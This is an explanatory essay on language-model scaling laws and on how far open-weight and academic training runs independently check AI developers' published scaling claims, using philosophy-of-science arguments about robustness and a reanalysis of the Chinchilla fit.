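# Open-weight and academic scaling studies as independent checks on AI developers' evidence

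## Scaling laws and the developer claims to be checked

A scaling law for language models is a fitted equation that predicts a model's loss, or another measure of its performance, from the size of the model, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text outside its training data, so a lower loss is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was one in seven, the error is about 1.95. Researchers fit scaling laws to many small training runs, and AI companies use the fitted curves to plan very large runs, which are so expensive that a company can seldom afford to repeat one.

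The best-known scaling results come from OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and neither company has published most of the runs behind them. Other groups have released models, training data or analyses that let outsiders test some of what the companies reported. These releases include Pythia from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Cerebras-GPT from the chip maker Cerebras Systems, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and Delphi from the open research project Marin. DeepSeek and Meta have also published scaling studies alongside their models.

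Developers claim that loss falls as a power law over many orders of magnitude, and that for any amount of compute there is a known best split between model size and data. They also claim that they can predict the final loss of a large run in advance, along with some abilities, such as writing working code. Forecasters and regulators rely on these claims. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used DeepMind's published tables to estimate GPT-4's size at 300 to 500 billion parameters, and the European Union's AI Act treats training compute as one sign that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

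### The basic equation

Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual rule of thumb that connects them for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Running the model forward on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, and so for the whole run

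C ≈ 6ND

Most later work writes the loss in a form that comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind paper that people usually call by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next word that no model could remove. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and dataset grow. With α at 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces the model-size term by about a fifth.

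Hoffmann and colleagues printed the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, that these values fit the data poorly. With them, the equation gives Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, a penalty of 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, and a loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss is 1.94. Chinchilla took about the same compute to train and does better because Gopher had too little data for its size.

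How, then, should a developer with a fixed C choose N and D? Since D = C/(6N), the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The middle term falls as N grows and the last term rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

at which 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for each quantity in turn:

N_opt = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β)

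D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^b, where b = α/(α + β)

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The best model size and the best amount of data grow as powers of compute, with exponents a and b that add to 1. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget. If a is larger than one half, the model should grow faster than its dataset.

### Finding the best split by experiment

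Researchers mostly estimate a and b in one of two ways. One is the IsoFLOP experiment, which holds compute fixed. Researchers pick a budget, say 10²⁰ FLOP, and train models of several sizes, each using the full budget, so larger models train on fewer tokens. Plotted against model size, final loss forms a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large see too little data. The minimum of a parabola fitted to the points gives the best size for that budget. Researchers then repeat this at other budgets and fit a power law to the minima. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, and got a = 0.49 and b = 0.51.

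*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses the same kind of experiment to guide the design of Meta's flagship model. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Extending the fitted line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta also found that the loss curves get flatter around their minimum as the budget grows, so a moderately wrong model size raises the loss only slightly. The two constants printed in Meta's formula (tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53) give about 10.5 trillion tokens, not 16.55 trillion. Presumably Meta worked with more digits than it printed, since changing the exponent by a few thousandths changes the result by trillions of tokens when extrapolating this far.

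A direct fit uses all the runs at once instead of finding the valleys first. It adjusts E, A, B, α and β in the equation for L(N, D) until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues measured closeness with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than squared error does, and started the search from a grid of different values in case it got stuck in a poor solution. They got a = 0.46 and b = 0.54. Unlike an IsoFLOP experiment, a direct fit predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, including combinations far from the best one. But it depends on the equation having the right form and on all five constants being right.

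### Loss as a power law

The original claim comes from Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained transformers, the standard type of language model, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one factor limited performance, loss followed a power law in that factor, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute.

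A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same number. An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues reported that the relations held across eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters, but only a little over two in data, so the evidence on data was considerably weaker than the range for compute suggests.

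These power laws contain no irreducible loss, so if they held forever, loss would fall to zero, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their own runs but expected it eventually. They estimated that the laws must fail at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (close to 10²⁴ FLOP), where the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than the data law permits, and warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Llama 3 405B used more compute than even the top of that range. Kaplan and colleagues also had no solid theory for any of the laws, and wrote that without one "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

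Kaplan and colleagues published the equations, the fitted constants, many graphs and a fairly full description of the training set-up. They did not publish a table of individual runs, and OpenAI did not release WebText2 or the trained models. An outsider can therefore train new models and check whether straight lines appear again, but cannot refit the equations to the original runs.

### Two answers on how to split compute

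Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with more compute should put most of it into a bigger model and stop training well before the loss levels off.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should instead grow in equal proportion. Besides the IsoFLOP experiment and the direct fit, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave a = 0.50. They attributed the disagreement mainly to learning-rate schedules that did not match the length of Kaplan's runs and to the small size of most of Kaplan's models.

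The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 leads to very different training plans when a developer scales up compute. For a 10,000-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponents imply a model about 830 times as large trained on 12 times the data, while Hoffmann's imply increasing both 100-fold.

DeepMind tested its answer by training Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 190 times the largest budget in the IsoFLOP experiment. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, but weaker evidence for any exact ratio of parameters to data, since a model of 50 or 90 billion parameters might also have beaten Gopher, and DeepMind trained nothing in between. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts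 the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable large runs. They also saw some curvature at high budgets, where the power law assumes a straight line, which would mean that their formula still overestimates the best size for large models.

The three methods in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" give similar exponents for how the optimal model size grows with compute (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46), but different amounts of training data for large models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the estimated optimum is 21.2 trillion tokens by the training-curve method, 26.5 trillion by the IsoFLOP method and 94.1 trillion by the direct fit.

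Most people took from the paper a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's own ratio. Companies do not always follow it, often for good reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, at about 1,875. Meta overtrained the small model on purpose, because a small model is cheap to run once it is trained. "Compute-optimal" means the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that expects millions of users also has to consider the cost of running the model.

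Hoffmann and colleagues published their exponents with error ranges, the fitted constants, a table of recommended sizes and the main settings for Chinchilla. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights or training data, and according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) it never released the raw results of the IsoFLOP runs either. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover model sizes and losses from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, which gave them 245 runs out of more than 400. Open studies release more. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), for example, trained 255 models at IsoFLOP budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and released every checkpoint and the training logs, though its largest budget is a thirtieth of DeepMind's largest.

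### The GPT-4 forecasts

A fitted curve is more impressive when it predicts something that has not happened yet. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are constants unrelated to the exponents above. OpenAI measured the loss on predicting tokens in its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI says it made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results, and that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". The extrapolation factor, the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, was therefore at least 10,000.

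The report shows the forecast as a graph. OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants or the size of the error, and the compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers cannot work out how much compute any of the models used. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. It published the forecast only alongside the result. None of this makes the claim doubtful in itself, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation or check whether other curves fitted to the same small models would have given a wrong forecast.

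Loss on a private codebase says little about what a model can do, and OpenAI tried to forecast that as well. It used HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes a short Python function and automatic tests decide whether the function works. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate shrinks roughly as a power of compute:

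−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive, and this α differs from the earlier ones. OpenAI extrapolated the curve to GPT-4 from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training had finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The graph in the report covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

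OpenAI's forecast uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it could include only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore predicts how quickly models improve at tasks that much smaller models can already do occasionally. It does not cover abilities that the small models lack entirely, which are the ones people worried about safety would most like to predict.

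OpenAI acknowledged that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same.

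### How large the open runs are

Outside testers can check these claims only with the compute available to them. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for its largest model and for the largest Pythia model. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* model card describes the largest run in the Delphi series, from 2026. Llama 3 405B represents the large industrial runs because Meta, unlike OpenAI, published its compute.

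| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Llama 3 405B used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 13 billion | 257 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | about 1,650 times as much |
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | about 1,580 times as much |
| Largest Delphi run | 25 billion | 600 billion | 1 × 10²³ | 380 times as much |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | – |

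GPT-4 has no row because OpenAI has not disclosed its compute. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 test of its own scaling law, would fall between Delphi and Llama 3. It used nearly six times the compute of the largest Delphi run.

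## What makes a study an independent check

Open studies support the developers' claims about scaling only if several things are true together. Written out, the argument is:

1. The open studies are independent of the developers whose claims they check.
2. They test the same claims that the developers make.
3. Their results agree with those claims.
4. What they find at small budgets also holds at frontier scale, meaning the training compute of the most capable models at a given time.
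5. So outsiders have good reason to believe what developers say about scaling at the frontier.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each of m steps in an argument has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then all m steps are correct with probability (1 − p)^m (Wimsatt, 1981, *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*). Someone who is 90% sure of each premise should therefore be only about 66% sure of all four together.

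Independence comes first because the value of agreement between the open studies and the developers depends on it. If both would have made the same mistakes, they would have agreed even if the developers' claims were false.

### Four kinds of check

The check that takes the least compute is a reanalysis, in which outsiders fit the original data again without training any models. It can reveal fitting mistakes, error bars that are too narrow, and conclusions that depend on the choice of curve. In one reanalysis, Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind's published constants fit DeepMind's own data poorly. But a reanalysis can't correct problems in the training runs themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that badly matched learning-rate schedules had distorted OpenAI's estimate of the best model size, and refitting the same runs would not have removed that distortion.

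A replication with the same design trains new models by the original recipe. It can reveal a bug in the original code, a lucky random seed, or a step the original researchers forgot to mention, but not a flaw in the recipe itself. A team that copied OpenAI's schedules and model sizes would presumably have got OpenAI's answer. Exact replication is rare in this field because outsiders have to substitute their own training text.

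Most open studies are replications on other data, often with a somewhat different architecture too. They can show whether a result depends on the original data or architecture. Agreement is more informative here than in an exact replication because it also extends the claim to new conditions. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since a different exponent could mean that the developer made a mistake or that the exponent varies with the text. Researchers can find out which by changing one thing at a time, as *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* does by training models at the same compute budgets on three different collections of text.

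The remaining kind of check is to fit a curve to small models, use it to predict the result for a larger one, then train that model and compare. This catches curves that match only the points used to fit them. The check is stronger if the researchers publish the prediction before the run has finished. However, one large run gives only one new point, and a wrong curve can pass close to it by luck. Marin's Delphi project dealt with part of this problem by training its larger test models at three budgets and with several random seeds, so readers can compare a prediction error with the ordinary variation between runs.

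### Shared sources of error

Two studies are independent, in the sense that matters for premise 1, if they do not share sources of error, so finding an error in one gives no reason to suspect the other. Whether the researchers know each other, or who funds them, matters only if it leads them to make the same mistakes.

Wimsatt shows that if m studies each have a probability p of being misleading, and they go wrong for unrelated reasons, the probability that all of them mislead is p^m. Three such studies, each with a one-in-five chance of being misleading, would all mislead less than 1% of the time.

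The formula fails when the mistakes have a common cause, and common causes are easy to miss. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, most with different simplifying assumptions, and nearly all of them implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade later found five assumptions that many of the models shared. All five were biologically wrong, and each made group selection look weaker than it is. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five.

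Some of the biologists who built these models were sympathetic to group selection, so ordinary bias does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames shared research habits, particularly treating a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals. Scaling researchers share habits too. Most fit similar equations, use some version of the Adam optimizer, and take much of their training text from the same web crawls. A university group with no stake in the outcome can pick up these habits from the developers' papers.

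Experiments can go wrong in the same way as models. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved by several methods. Most biologists now think the sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon (2017) use the case in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* to show how evidence can look varied and still have a common fault.

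Studies always have something in common, but according to Stegenga and Menon, only shared assumptions that are open to doubt make them less independent. If two instruments both rely on wave optics, their agreement is no weaker as evidence, because nobody seriously expects wave optics to be false. By the same standard, scaling studies can all compute loss in the same way without harm. Their shared use of power laws is more of a problem, since Hoffmann and colleagues themselves saw signs of a curve where a power law requires a straight line.

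### Agreement between imperfect models

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that every model simplifies, but a result that follows from many differently simplified models probably does not depend on the simplifications. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober attacked this idea in 1993. As Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis*, they argued that if a theorist knows at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if the theorist knows they are all false, or has no idea whether any is true, their agreement on a result is no evidence for it. Orzack and Sober suspected Levins of trying to confirm theories without observations.

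*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) argues that most scientific models are partly true and partly false. A set of models may share one part, C, and differ in another, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C gives the result R when combined with each V, and the V's cover most of the plausible alternatives, then C is probably what produces R. Researchers use observation to choose C and to test what follows from it.

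The open studies share a core, which is a transformer learning to predict the next token of human text. They differ in corpus, tokenizer, optimizer and hardware. The transformer belongs in the core because the developers' claims are about transformers, so it is not a serious limitation that all the open suites discussed here use them.

Orzack and Sober's objection also has less force against training runs than against mathematical models, because a training run is an observation. The objection keeps its force against extrapolations, because every fitted scaling law is an approximation. Even if five scaling laws agree about the loss of a model that nobody has trained, somebody still has to train the model to check the prediction.

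### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that philosophers have been wrong to explain the value of varied evidence by independence at all. The paper's main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He tried other pollens in case the grains' unusual shape was responsible, and they moved too. He then tried powdered minerals in case the cause was a vital force in living matter, and those also moved. Decades later the physicist Jean Perrin drew on a long series of such experiments to argue that the motion came from the fluid itself.

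Many of these experiments were almost identical, using the same liquid and the same way of suspending the particles, so if one was misleading, the next probably was too. Each was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. In Schupbach's account, a new test adds something if the favoured hypothesis would lead us to expect the same result again and a rival that hasn't yet been ruled out would lead us to expect a different one.

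This seems compatible with defining independence as the absence of shared errors, where a shared error is a rival explanation that neither study can rule out. But on Schupbach's account, one has to specify the error, because two studies can be independent with respect to a bug in the code but completely dependent with respect to the choice of equation.

Outside studies can test other explanations for OpenAI's finding that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. The result might have been a peculiarity of OpenAI's training text, WebText2, but finding a smooth fall on a different corpus rules that out. It might have come from a bug, which a separately written codebase is unlikely to reproduce. Cerebras trained its models on its own processors, so any smooth fall in their loss cannot be a quirk of the graphics chips that most laboratories use. OpenAI might also have left runs that did not fit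 the trend out of its graphs. No outside study can settle whether it did, but a project that publishes all its runs can show that a smooth curve appears without such selection. None of these checks rules out a bend in the curve at budgets above 10²³ FLOP, because none of the fully open runs described earlier could have detected one there.

Lehtinen (2024) argues in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* that agreement between models can raise confidence somewhat without strict independence, but that reaching high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The paper is about theoretical derivations, but the distinction between raising confidence and reaching high confidence seems just as useful for experiments.

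### How much a second study adds

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider gives a developer's claim a probability of 0.5, and that a study will agree with the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Agreement is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so one agreeing study moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. A second agreeing study with entirely separate sources of error triples the odds again to 9:1, a probability of 0.90.

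Now suppose there is an even chance that the second study has the same flaws as the first and simply repeats its answer, right or wrong. Then

P(both agree, if the claim is true) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855

P(both agree, if the claim is false) = 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195

and the probability that the claim is true is 0.855/(0.855 + 0.195), or about 0.81. The possibility of a shared error has wiped out more than half of what the second study would have added.

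Further studies also add little if they may all share the same flaw. If there is an even chance that every later study simply repeats the first, four agreeing studies give a 0.83 probability that the claim is true, compared with 0.99 for four independent studies. A fifth agreeing study even lowers the 0.83 very slightly, because such perfect agreement makes it more likely that the later studies are repeating the first.

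In this example, a study that disagrees with the claim is stronger evidence than one that agrees. Disagreement is seven times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (0.7 against 0.1), so one disagreeing study alone would lower the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.13.

All this assumes that the outsider knows how reliable the studies are. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, drop that assumption and get a surprising result. They imagine an instrument that is perfectly reliable with probability r. If it is not reliable, it gives a positive report at random with probability a, whatever the facts are. The same model fits a witness who either knows the truth or is guessing. Is it better to get two positive reports from one such source or from two separate ones? Two sources are better only if

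(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1/2

With r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the left side is 0.72, so a single source is better. Starting from even odds, two positive reports from one source raise the probability of the reported fact to 0.96, while one positive report from each of two sources raises it to 0.92. A guesser who says yes only a tenth of the time would rarely say yes twice in a row, so the second report is good evidence that the source is not guessing.

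A laboratory that repeatedly made risky forecasts and published all of them would earn trust. But Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can make the hypothesis less probable. This tends to happen when there was little trust in the instrument to begin with, it usually gives positive reports regardless, and its tests are weak. A company that announced only its successful forecasts would be close to this case.

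The errors in flawed scaling studies, however, are systematic rather than random. A learning-rate schedule of the wrong length, for example, pushes the result in the same direction every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, changed the model so that unreliable sources are systematically biased. Varied evidence is better again in that version, although exceptions reappear once sources can be partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models treat an unreliable source's report as worthless. That assumption is too harsh for scaling research, because OpenAI's schedules may have spoiled its estimate of the best model size, but its runs were still informative about whether larger models reach a lower loss.

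### What the open projects share with the developers

The table lists what each project released and what it adopted from others, as a guide to how independent each study is. The Cerebras-GPT entry is based on the announcement by Dey and colleagues, and the Delphi entry on the model card from marin-community, Marin's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| Project | Who trained the models | What they released | What they borrowed | Commercial interest |
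|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | Models of many sizes, checkpoints and code; the training text was public | Standard transformer design, but not the 20-token rule | None obvious |
| Cerebras-GPT | Cerebras Systems | Seven models with checkpoints, free for commercial use | DeepMind's 20-token rule; EleutherAI's training text | Sells the hardware that trained the models |
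| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | Models, training data, code and checkpoints | Standard transformer design; web text | None obvious |
| *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* | Academic researchers | 255 models, checkpoints and training logs | DeepMind's IsoFLOP design | None obvious |
| Delphi | Marin, an open research project | Checkpoints, the data behind every graph, and code that rebuilds the training text | IsoFLOP design; architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3; Llama 3's tokenizer; public datasets, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC | None obvious |
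| DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek | Finished models, but not the small scaling runs | IsoFLOP design | Develops and sells its own models |
| Llama 3 | Meta | Finished models, but not the small scaling runs | IsoFLOP design | Develops its own models and products |

Borrowing does the most damage when a project borrows the result that needs checking. Dey and colleagues trained all seven Cerebras-GPT models on 20 tokens per parameter because DeepMind had reported that this ratio was best. Taken alone, the seven models would be equally likely to agree with that rule whether the best ratio was 20 or 40, so by the calculation above their agreement should not change anyone's mind. The same models do test whether loss falls smoothly, because Cerebras had to measure the losses itself.

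Cerebras-GPT and Pythia also share a corpus, the Pile, a large public collection of text that EleutherAI assembled. Dey and colleagues chose it partly so that their models would complement Pythia. The shared corpus makes the two suites easier to compare, but if something about the Pile makes loss unusually regular, it would affect both suites.

Delphi may be among the more independent projects in the table, even though it borrowed the most components. Its architecture and tokenizer come from companies that presumably chose them because they worked well at scale. But Marin fitted its own curve to its own runs, and it trained with an unusual optimizer, AdamH. AdamH holds the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, so the recipe does not need weight decay, the usual technique of steadily shrinking the weights. If loss still falls predictably with AdamH, the regularity does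 not depend on the standard optimizer settings.

Meta and DeepSeek are developers checking other developers. Their scaling experiments are valuable, and both companies had good reason to do them carefully, since they planned to spend large sums based on the results. But outsiders can verify less than the term "open-weight" may suggest. Anyone can download Llama 3 405B and measure its loss on any text, which gives one point at the far end of the curve. The rest of the curve came from much smaller models, which Meta does not list among its releases, so nobody outside the company can refit the curve or see whether other reasonable choices would have led to a different model size.

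Premise 1 is reasonably well supported for the claim that loss falls smoothly, because the open projects differ in corpus, code, optimizer and hardware. It is weaker for claims about the exact form of the equation, because many groups took that form from the same few papers.

### Checks by interested parties

Commercial interest matters because it can raise the chance that a study agrees with a false claim. If it raised that chance from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example above, one agreeing study would bring the probability that the claim is true to 0.60 instead of 0.75.

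It is not always obvious which result a company would prefer. Cerebras wanted to show that its machines could train good models quickly, and Dey and colleagues end their announcement by mentioning that customers can rent them through a cloud service. Cerebras had no particular stake in DeepMind being right, so readers should be more wary of its comparisons with other companies' models and hardware than of the general shape of its loss curve. Meta and DeepSeek compete with OpenAI and Google and probably have an interest in correcting them, but all developers benefit if investors believe that spending more on compute brings predictable returns.

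A check by a party with a stake in the result can still be strong if other people can repeat it. Motives matter most when readers have to take the researchers' word for what they did. Once Cerebras had released its models, anyone who doubted the reported losses could measure them. A company that knows its results can be checked also has more reason to be careful before it publishes. A company that releases everything may therefore provide better evidence than a disinterested university group that releases only a graph.

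The strength of this reply depends on how hard the work is to repeat. Redrawing Delphi's graphs takes little effort because the data is published, and each row links to the log of the run it came from. A run at Delphi's smallest compute budget, 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would take a few hours on one modern graphics chip. The largest run used about 33,000 times as much compute, so outsiders are least likely to repeat the run that matters most for extrapolation. Repeating a study can also get harder over time. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the Pile, which has been taken down because of copyright problems, so retraining them from scratch is harder than it was in 2023. The finished models are still useful for measuring loss.

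Somebody also has to do the checking. DeepMind's faulty constants were in print for two years before Besiroglu and colleagues published their correction. If DeepMind had published a table of the runs, a sceptical reader could have refitted the equation in an afternoon.

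## Re-fitting the developers' published results

Outsiders can sometimes recover a developer's data from a published graph. Papers often store graphs as vector graphics, which are lists of drawing instructions that give the coordinates and colour of every dot, sometimes to ten decimal places. The dots are harder to locate precisely in a graph saved as a grid of pixels.

DeepMind published its graph of the Chinchilla training runs as a vector graphic. Each dot is one run, its position shows the compute and model size, and its colour shows the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI converted the graph to a text format and wrote a program to read off the dots. They calculated the number of training tokens (D) from the compute (C) and model size (N), using D = C/(6N). To get the losses, they matched each dot's colour to the scale printed beside the graph. That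 scale has only 256 shades for losses from 2.00 to 5.00, so a recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01.

Model sizes were harder to read because their axis has no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the middle of each printed label marked its value. Less than two weeks later, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), repeated the extraction and mistakenly concluded that they had some model sizes wrong by about 10%. The post had taken a dashed line near the top of the axis to mark 40 billion parameters. A second graph in the same figure put the line at 39.554 billion, and the original positions are consistent with that value. The 1% error near one end of the logarithmic axis had grown to about 10% towards the other. The post's refit still shows how much such an error would matter. With the shifted sizes, A fell from 482 to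 370, but α fell only from 0.35 to 0.33, and β stayed at 0.37.

### The correction to Chinchilla

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and repeated DeepMind's direct fit, leaving out five with unusually high losses. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The re-fitted equation has a higher irreducible loss than DeepMind's, and its data term shrinks faster as the dataset grows. The table applies the formulas for N_opt and D_opt to Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The unrounded constants come from comments DeepMind left in its paper's source file.

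| Constants | α | β | Best model size | Best dataset | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

DeepMind's own equation implies that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, was much too large for its compute. Under the corrected equation, the best model for that compute is almost exactly the one DeepMind built. The exponent a, which describes how the best model size grows with compute, also becomes 0.51. That is close to the 0.50 and 0.49 from DeepMind's other two methods, whereas the original direct fit gave about 0.46.

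Rounding caused most of the poor fit. The printed equation rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28. D is around 10¹¹ for a typical run, and (10¹¹)^0.0049 is about 1.13, so the rounding makes the data term about 13% too large. Restoring the missing digits closes nearly nine-tenths of the gap between DeepMind's equation and the best-fitting one, as measured by log-likelihood, a standard score for how well an equation fits data. The remaining gap is far too large to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶).

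The rest came from the optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants. It stops when a step improves the fit by less than a set amount. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the search stopped before it reached the best values.

The early stop also explains why DeepMind's error ranges were so narrow. DeepMind reported a range for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which makes their 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since error ranges shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would take about 50² × 240 = 600,000 runs, and DeepMind probably made fewer than 500. DeepMind had estimated its ranges by bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation to many random resamples of the runs to see how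 much the constants vary. But each refit also stopped early, so the constants barely moved from where the search had started.

After the first version of the reanalysis appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed that averaging the errors had caused the early stop. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) later showed in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, how easily such a search can get stuck. When they fitted the reconstructed runs starting from DeepMind's published constants, the search ended almost where it began. Starting from 4,500 different points gave a better fit.

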